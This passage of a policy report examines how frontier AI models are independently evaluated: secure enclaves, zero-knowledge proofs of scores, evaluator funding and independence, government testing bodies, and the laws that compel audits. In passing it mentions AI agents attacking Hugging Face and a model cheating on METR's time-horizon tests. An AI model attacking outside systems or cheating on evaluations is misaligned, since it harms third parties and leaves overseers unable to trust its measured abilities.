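5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

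OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using the public model GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the exercise took 28 minutes. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call.

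*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in the first test to involve real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. The private and government testers therefore had the same access on the same terms.

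The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing, according to a figure Trask and colleagues cite from Nvidia, the chip's maker. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort, and a small evaluator may find them harder to afford than the chips.

The 2026 pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and both signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of its code for running Gemini was also secret and did not fit the list of approved functions, so AVERI could not rule out that this code could leak the questions. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. The same method would protect a tester much better if it used a rival's cloud and an independent verifier.

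*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also has the enclave publish a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers who later use the model in another enclave can check that its fingerprint matches. Without this check, a company could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one.

Their prototype was slow because its enclaves could not use AI chips. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, against 202 for an ordinary setup with a graphics chip. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip. The paper gives a lower figure of 21.7 times because it compares the two kinds of chip without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with AI chips to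 bring the overhead down to as little as five times, and judging by Nvidia's figure, it is probably much lower now.

An enclave cannot show that the questions were good or that the tester drew out the model's best performance. It also depends on the chipmaker keeping its keys safe, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between those chips could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is to support larger clusters.

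The US centre, CAISI, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop privacy-preserving evaluation methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. If these methods become cheap and routine, private evaluators may gain more than governments, since companies have less reason to trust a small organisation with their secrets than a government.

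### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof deals with a different worry, that a company might invent its score or get it from another model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. The developer converts the model's calculations into a form suitable for proofs and publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
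2. It runs the model on the test in the normal way and records the answers.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gives that answer to that question.
4. It publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can check them quickly without seeing the weights.

A customer who later suspects that the company has switched models can ask it to prove that an answer came from a model with the same fingerprint. Unlike an enclave, this proof does not require anyone to trust a chipmaker.

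The proofs used to be very slow to produce. In South and colleagues' experiments, one proof for a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes to produce, though less than three seconds to check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes.

The computing time required has since fallen much further. *Sable* (2026) compares recent systems by their time per parameter per token. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second, while FlashProve, a newer system, takes 0.56 and also keeps the weights secret. Some of the improvement comes from a faster chip. FlashProve's figure counts only active parameters, because many large models use just part of their network for each token.

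At that rate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need 0.056 seconds of proving per token. A benchmark of 500 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take just under eight hours on one chip, which any AI company could afford. An agent test with 100 tasks of a million tokens each would take about 65 days on one chip, and probably longer, because FlashProve's figure comes from short texts and long ones need extra work. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes proofs for commercial AI services, also needs about 32 to 64 bytes of storage per parameter, or 32 to 64 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

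*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a faster proof method, which takes milliseconds where zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the proofs include some of the model's weights, so a company with a closed model might not want to publish thousands of proofs.

The main drawback for outside testers is that the developer normally has to see the questions in order to produce the proof. The proof can hide the questions from the public, but the developer is the party most likely to train on them. A tester who wants to keep questions secret from the developer would do better with an enclave.

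A valid proof can also support a misleading score. If a developer tests 27 variants and publishes only the best result, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the proof of that result will still be valid. It will also be valid if the model memorised the answers in training or the company chose an easy test. Proofs would be most useful for public benchmarks, where outsiders can judge the questions but currently have to trust the company's reported score.

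### The risk of theft

Wider access gives thieves more targets. Theft of the weights would be the worst outcome because, like an open release, it could not be reversed. More limited access can still be risky. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that leaked notes on how to get past a filter would help criminals. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

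Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk with ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, because AI companies often hire one another's researchers. They also mention nuclear inspection, in which over 300 experts from about 80 countries visit sensitive sites. These points are reasonable, but some members of both teams work on evaluation and would benefit from greater access.

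The risk of losing a model's weights grows with the number of testers. If each of ten organisations had an independent 1% chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A single government tester with the same security would add only 1%. Small organisations may also be easier to steal from, and specialists make mistakes, as the evaluation partner did when it accidentally connected its hacking tests to the internet.

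The risk of stolen weights is a serious problem for distributed evaluation only if every tester needs a copy of them. Hundreds of outsiders can query a model, even one with some safeguards removed, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A smaller group could do the deeper tests on site or through a secure enclave. If the safeguards against biological weapons are removed, a tester could misuse the model's answers without stealing anything, so companies have good reason to vet those testers as carefully as they vet their own staff.

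## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who can silence the tester

A tester with full access can still write a misleading report if someone else controls her income, her questions or her right to publish. Almost every evaluator claims to be independent, but outsiders can do little with that claim unless they break it into parts they can check.

| Part | What to ask | A case that raises the question |
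|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who pays the tester, in money or in kind? | OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark |
| Selection | Who picks the tester, and who can drop it? | OpenAI chose the outsiders who investigated its own agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Scope | Who decides what the tester may look into? | OpenAI limited that investigation to one week in July |
| Publication | Who can delay, cut or block the report? | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
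| Staff movement | Where did the testers work before, and where might they go next? | An Anthropic employee left in 2026 to join METR |
| Political pressure | Can officials change the findings, or punish the tester for them? | US officials told the government's own testing centre to stop publishing |

A tester may be independent in some respects and not in others. An academic who downloads an open-weight model is independent in nearly all of them, because no company chose her, limited her questions or has a right to read her draft. The hard cases are testers who need something that only the company or the government can give them.

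### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Brundage and colleagues looked for evidence from any industry on better ways to pay auditors and found very little. The main exception is a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different way of organising environmental audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

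From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, take water and air samples, and send the results to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

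Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

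- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

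Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone thinking about AI evaluators, because it means the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

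Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, nearly all of it in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the overall fall in emissions at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

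However, hardly any more plants met the legal limit. The improvement came from the worst polluters, because they had the most reason to fear honest reports. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants at up to one and a half times the limit.

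Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They give good reasons to think the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose who to hire next year. Random assignment would do little if the fee were too low to cover the sampling.

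Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one, and the plant pays a fixed price. This suggests that regulated companies can fund their own audits if they have no say in who gets the money. The trial doesn't prove this, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

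### How much of this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues think auditors face a conflict of interest wherever the audited party hires them, but they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI differs from factory pollution in several relevant ways.

In Gujarat, a second team could learn roughly what the right answer was by putting the same instrument in the same pipe, but AI evaluators often have no right answer to compare with. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. The difference between two honest evaluators' results could easily be larger than the amount by which a dishonest evaluator would need to misstate one. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be premature until they agree on a method, and might only encourage them to copy each other.

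Back-checks would still work for narrower questions. A second team could rerun the same test on the same version of the model, or reread a sample of the transcripts. It would have to check a larger share of reports than back-checkers did in Gujarat, because AI evaluators publish so few. If the second team checks a random 20% of reports, it has an 89% chance of catching an auditor who files ten false ones, but only a 36% chance of catching an evaluator who files two. For an evaluator that publishes as rarely as METR, the second team would need to check every report, but this would not take many people.

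Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 certified firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, all able to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues guess that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on testing frontier AI for safety, and many of them specialise. A lottery should not assign SecureBio's virology tests to METR, for example. A lottery among three or four qualified groups in each field would be possible, and the winner could keep the job for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as it certainly would with an AI company.

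AI companies can also put pressure on evaluators by controlling access to their models. A Gujarat auditor wanted the fee, but an AI evaluator may want early access to the next model even more, and it can lose that access even if it takes no fee. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove this pressure. Compulsory assignment would help, because a company that had to accept its assigned evaluator could not punish it by withholding the next model.

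The Gujarat auditors were private firms, and they reported much more truthfully after a public authority stopped the plants from choosing them and someone began checking their work. This is encouraging for distributed evaluation, but it suggests that testers may need a central body to keep them independent.

### METR's money and METR's friends

METR gets most of its money from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including donations they direct others to make. This is stricter than the rules most auditors in other industries follow, since their clients pay them.

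METR relies on free use of the companies' models for its general research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a company that withdrew that access would disrupt more than one evaluation.

UK AISI is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This government money makes METR less dependent on any one group of philanthropists. But because UK AISI helps fund METR, agreement between the two on a finding is slightly weaker evidence than if they had no connection.

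METR refuses the companies' money but still needs their goodwill. None of the four companies in its early 2026 pilot on internal AI agents could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR let any company leave the pilot without the public being told, at any time before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked the draft findings it saw, and left.

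METR also described how its need for good relations affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted something removed. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by the report, and its candour about these decisions is a reason to trust it more. But a business choosing between AI suppliers, or an official deciding which company to worry about, would want those comparisons more than almost anything in the report.

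Critics were more interested in METR's personal connections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. People at METR and elsewhere had also drawn criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in the dangers of AI.

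Two connections between testers and AI companies stood out. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to testing its models.

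The spokesperson's answer addresses only the complaint that an investigator was examining a company that a spouse helped to govern. It doesn't cover future work on OpenAI, where the connection now exists. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report, so readers will be able to check whether it does. The critics also had interests of their own. The executives run the companies that METR investigates, and the White House preferred to let the industry police itself.

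Stopping people from moving between AI companies and evaluators would be hard. METR's head, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, has explained that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore needs people who could otherwise work at those companies, and has to compete with them on pay. Hiring only people with no connection to the industry would make METR look more independent, but it would understand those safety arguments less well.

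The Gujarat trial suggests paying more attention to the terms of an evaluation than to the people who carry it out. Whoever the investigators were, OpenAI's power to choose them and limit them to a single week would probably have shaped what the public learned more than an investigator's marriage did, though the marriage is easy to write about.

### Evaluators that take fees

Many evaluators charge for their work. Arena, for example, sells evaluation services to some of the developers whose models it ranks. Companies ranging from AI start-ups to the defence contractor Booz Allen test AI systems for clients.

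It matters a lot whether the client is the AI system's buyer or its developer. A hospital that pays to test a chatbot it may buy wants to know about the faults. The chatbot's developer may want to know about them too, but would prefer that its customers not find out. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing may turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis.

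A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most obvious temptation to favor the client, but the evaluator still hopes for another contract next year. Accountants try to limit this pressure by keeping each client to no more than about 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. That would be difficult in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator that worked only for six frontier companies, in equal shares, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

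A paying developer can also get a flattering report without anyone falsifying a result, by ordering favorable tests. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and ignore questions such as how often a model introduces security flaws into the code it writes. His company sells evaluations, so he has a reason to criticize other people's. But parts of today's testing did grow out of companies' efforts to advertise their models, and a developer paying for a test has little reason to ask for the questions that others leave out.

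### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI gets its small budget from the US government and takes no fees from developers. Private evaluators find this financial independence from developers the hardest kind to achieve. CAISI's problems are with publication and political pressure.

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre, then still called CAISI, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised its report.

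The instruction came as officials grew more worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a good reason to keep some findings secret, but a weaker reason to pause all the reports. The centre could have published overall scores, or its findings on how well a model's safeguards work, and left out anything that resembled instructions for causing harm.

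Officials were also competing for control of the work. Some thought the executive order had given another group a job that the centre was already doing. An outsider can't tell how much of the decision was about security and how much was about who controlled the work.

In its June letter, the Office of Senator Budd also asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The office argued that outside researchers build on the centre's findings, and that the centre's reports on security holes in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked policymakers to give the centre more support. OpenAI may simply have thought the centre did good work, but it is awkward for a tester to need the companies it tests to lobby for it.

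The pause was not complete, since the centre published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after news of the instruction broke. That makes the lack of reports on American models harder to interpret. If a government publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of its own companies' models, each report may be accurate while together they mislead readers into thinking the foreign models have more flaws. There is also an innocent explanation, because the centre's access to unreleased American models depends on agreements with their developers.

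After the centre lost two directors in 2026, the administration reportedly planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on 12 October, attributed this to a report by The Information, a technology news site. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. According to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. One of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing would therefore supervise these senior staff.

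A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story, said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Critics feared that officials might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example, but one would be hard to find because informal reporting leaves few records and outsiders cannot compare findings that are not published.

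Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence, and perhaps money. That is a reasonable argument, because the centre is small and has no permanent director, and an independent tester is not much use if nobody listens to it. The people who decide on AI policy are in the White House, and a warning may reach them faster if the centre is close to them. However, the centre could have had both influence and independence if officials briefed the president first and published afterwards, as government statisticians do in many countries.

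### UK AISI

UK AISI is in a stronger position than CAISI, at least for now. Brundage and colleagues report that it has £66 million a year in funding and over 100 technical staff. They single it out among government testers for how much it publishes about its methods and findings, though they still call the amount limited. It also published a report on its own accident with Claude Mythos 5, which a tester concerned only with its image could have tried to hide.

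But it is part of the British government, and its openness seems to come more from ministers' choices than from any legal guarantee. Ministers decide its budget and could narrow its work, replace its leaders or tell it to publish less. No order like the American one has come to light, which is reassuring about the current government, but the American centre also published regularly until it was told to stop.

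Like METR, UK AISI depends on voluntary access, which a company could withdraw. Because UK AISI is publicly funded, its staff don't need a developer's fee, but they may still worry that a harsh report will lose them early access to the next model.

A government tester may also face a conflict of interest that private evaluators mostly avoid. Its government may want AI companies to invest in the country, or may want to use their models for defence and intelligence. Staff can then tell which findings would be inconvenient, even without an order from a minister.

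### Rules for individual evaluators

Most of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose are familiar from accounting. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Auditors should keep auditing separate from consulting. People who move between a company and an evaluator should wait a set period before working on that company's audit. A public register should list the connections that remain.

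Experts are scarce, so if every recent employee of a frontier company had to wait two years before working on an audit, some audits might have nobody who understood the system. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while somebody else leads the audit and signs it. Under that rule, METR's recruit from Anthropic could help METR understand Anthropic's training methods but could not decide whether Anthropic was safe.

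They also want standard contracts. Each evaluator now negotiates its own terms in private, so a company can shop around for the one that asks for the least. Standard terms on access and publication would give companies less reason to do this. Evaluators including METR and SecureBio founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the forum's first standard already requires members to disclose their financial dependence on others.

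None of this stops companies from choosing their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would check the quality of audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, so they are proposing rules for themselves and stand to gain if audits become routine.

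### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several groups that could pay evaluators instead of the developers. They don't recommend one, because there is so little evidence. Each has an attraction and a likely drawback:

| Who would pay | Attraction | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may care little about disasters too large for any policy to cover |
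| A fund run by a regulator | Developers can't reward a lenient evaluator | Politicians may influence the regulator |
| Businesses that use AI in risky settings | They want to know about faults before they buy | They may ignore harm to people who aren't their customers |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single company controls the money | If an industry body runs it, the companies control the money together |

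A levy could be small. A 0.1% levy on a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million, twice what the US government gives CAISI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes combining pooled money with assigned evaluators, much as the Gujarat trial did. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards. AI companies that chose to take part would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to them.

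The plan favors private auditors partly on the expectation that government agencies will become less independent. It cites two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. If the government can't easily keep its own testers free of politics, it might do better to supervise private ones.

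A White House that can silence a government tester could also pressure a federal clearinghouse to withdraw an awkward auditor's accreditation or send it only minor cases. Gujarat's software offers a partial defence because it prevents officials from choosing a friendly auditor. The clearinghouse could publish the code for its lottery and a list of the auditors in it, so that anyone could see if a name was missing.

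The voluntary fee is a bigger weakness. Plants in the trial could not replace an auditor they disliked, but an AI company could leave the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to stay.

Even an independent tester can be useless if its instructions are too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required employers to have their AI hiring tools audited. The law seems to have covered too little to change what employers did. Choosing the auditors at random would not have helped, because they would all have had the same short list of questions.

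## Authority: who can compel a test and act on its result

New York City required employers to get an audit, but no US law in force in December 2026 requires an AI company to let outsiders test a frontier model. When President Trump signed the June order on voluntary government testing, Representative Lori Trahan objected that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", in a statement quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Some agencies have older powers that apply to AI companies, but the government's testers have none of those powers.

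### Four powers

Authority over AI testing consists of four powers, and a body can hold any of them without the others:

- The power to require a test means that a company has to let someone examine its model or its controls, even if it would rather not.
- The power to demand evidence covers documents, logs and testimony.
- The power to make findings public matters most when the company objects.
- The power to delay or punish includes blocking a release, ordering changes and imposing fines.

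A body that lacks one of these powers often can't make good use of the others. For example, a regulator that can fine companies but can't demand their records has to wait for a leak or an accident to reveal a violation.

| Body | Require a test | Demand evidence | Make findings public | Delay or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No | Yes, if ministers and its agreements allow | No |
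| CAISSI | No | No | Yes, but officials told it to pause | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only through a settlement or order | Yes | Partly, through complaints and settlements | Can sue and seek court orders |
| California | No | Incident reports | Companies must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models | Fines |
| New York, from 2027 | No | Incident reports and company disclosures | Same as California | Fines |
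| Illinois | A yearly audit from 2028 | Incident reports, risk summaries and redacted audits | Companies must publish a redacted audit | Fines |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | No general duty to publish | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
| A private evaluator such as METR | No | No | As far as its contracts allow | No |

UK AISI and CAISSI both test closed models by agreement, and a company that ended its agreement would break no law.

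A government can also use its control over publication to withhold information. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the rules for the voluntary federal reviews, but the White House had no obligation to agree.

### Agencies that can compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony without a company's agreement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency had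 also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a company refuses such a demand, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.

The FTC's subpoena power gives it a much stronger position than any evaluator has had. OpenAI could restrict the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to a single week in July, but it can't set the limits of a subpoena itself. It can only ask the FTC or a court to narrow it.

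The FTC investigates whether a company treated its customers unfairly or misled them, not whether its models are safe. A company that openly admitted its model was dangerous might not have deceived anyone. The agency's authority is therefore most effective against companies that break their promises. If a developer publishes a safety policy and then ignores it, the FTC can use the policy as evidence against the developer, even if no law required the developer to write one.

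The FTC is exposed to the same political pressure as CAISI. *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court case on the president's power to remove officials, was about an FTC commissioner.

The US government can take a model off the market without any law on AI testing. Its export controls kept Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for more than two weeks in June 2026. Findings by Amazon's researchers had prompted the controls, so outsiders' findings can have serious consequences if officials choose to act on them. But export controls are a clumsy way to deal with an unsafe model, because they are meant to restrict foreigners' access.

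### How an order or a law helps a private auditor

Private auditors have no powers of their own, but a government can make a company hire an auditor, give the auditor access to its records and publish the findings. The FTC has done this through settlements for years. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook required the company to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for two decades. Unlike an AI company today, Facebook could not cancel the assessments after a bad one.

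The Facebook case also shows that a compelled assessment can miss a serious problem. The settlement required Facebook to get an assessment, but Facebook chose the assessor. It hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. A year later, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users. The settlement did give the FTC grounds to act, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

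### What three US states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by saying that it used none.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework and report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As introduced, the bill would also have made large developers hire outside auditors to review their safety plans, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE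 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

New York, unlike California, will have a dedicated office inside its financial regulator. Large developers will pay for the office and file a disclosure statement with the state every two years. The regulator can also write rules on what else companies must report or publish. It could perhaps use these rules to get much more detail about outside tests, but a reporting rule would not require companies to have the tests done.

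Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
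| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, and probably the new office | Attorney general |

Accounts of enforcement in New York differ. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes the attorney general as the only enforcer in all three states. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* says the new office will enforce some provisions itself. If Davis Polk is right, the officials who read the companies' reports will be able to act on some of them without persuading another department to sue.

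### The Illinois audit in detail

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reporting. The developer writes the framework and decides which capabilities count as dangerous. If it set a lax threshold and stuck to it, an honest auditor would have to report that it complied. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but the Act does not require anyone to test the model.

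The Act's rules on who can be an auditor are fairly loose. Auditors need "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with people who understand frontier AI safety. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Otherwise the developer can hire whoever it likes and can switch auditors the next year. The Act doesn't say whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepts, would count as a financial interest.

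Auditors gain a right to see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. METR had to negotiate for access like that. But a developer can make auditors do all their reading on its premises and stop them from copying documents or even taking notes. An auditor who has to write a long technical report from memory will probably leave things out.

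Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would threaten security if published, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. METR had a similar arrangement with Anthropic in November, but this one is required by law.

The state may see little more of the report than the public does. The Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to it "with redactions". But the Act also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. A company and the state could easily end up in court over whether officials are entitled to the unredacted report.

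A bad audit does not stop a company from selling its model. From 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This part of the Act works as a register of companies and their owners, and developers don't have to pass a test to get on it, although the filing requirement might alarm people who fear licensing.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity or the loss of a customer who requires a clean audit could cost it far more.

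The Illinois law may have effects outside the state. A developer can comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires outside audits that are at least as strict. The delay until 2028 also gives evaluators about a year and a half from the signing to hire and train people for work that few of them do now.

### The European Union

The European Commission is the only body in the table that can require a test of a frontier model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can do this to check whether a company has complied when the company's documents leave doubt, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of scientists that advises the Commission can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert.

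The experts must be independent of AI developers. The Commission can demand access for them through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois.

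A private evaluator appointed this way would have the Commission's authority behind it. METR already advises the European AI Office, so its staff or people like them could plausibly do this work. They would no longer need the developer's goodwill to access the model, although METR would still need it for its other work with that company.

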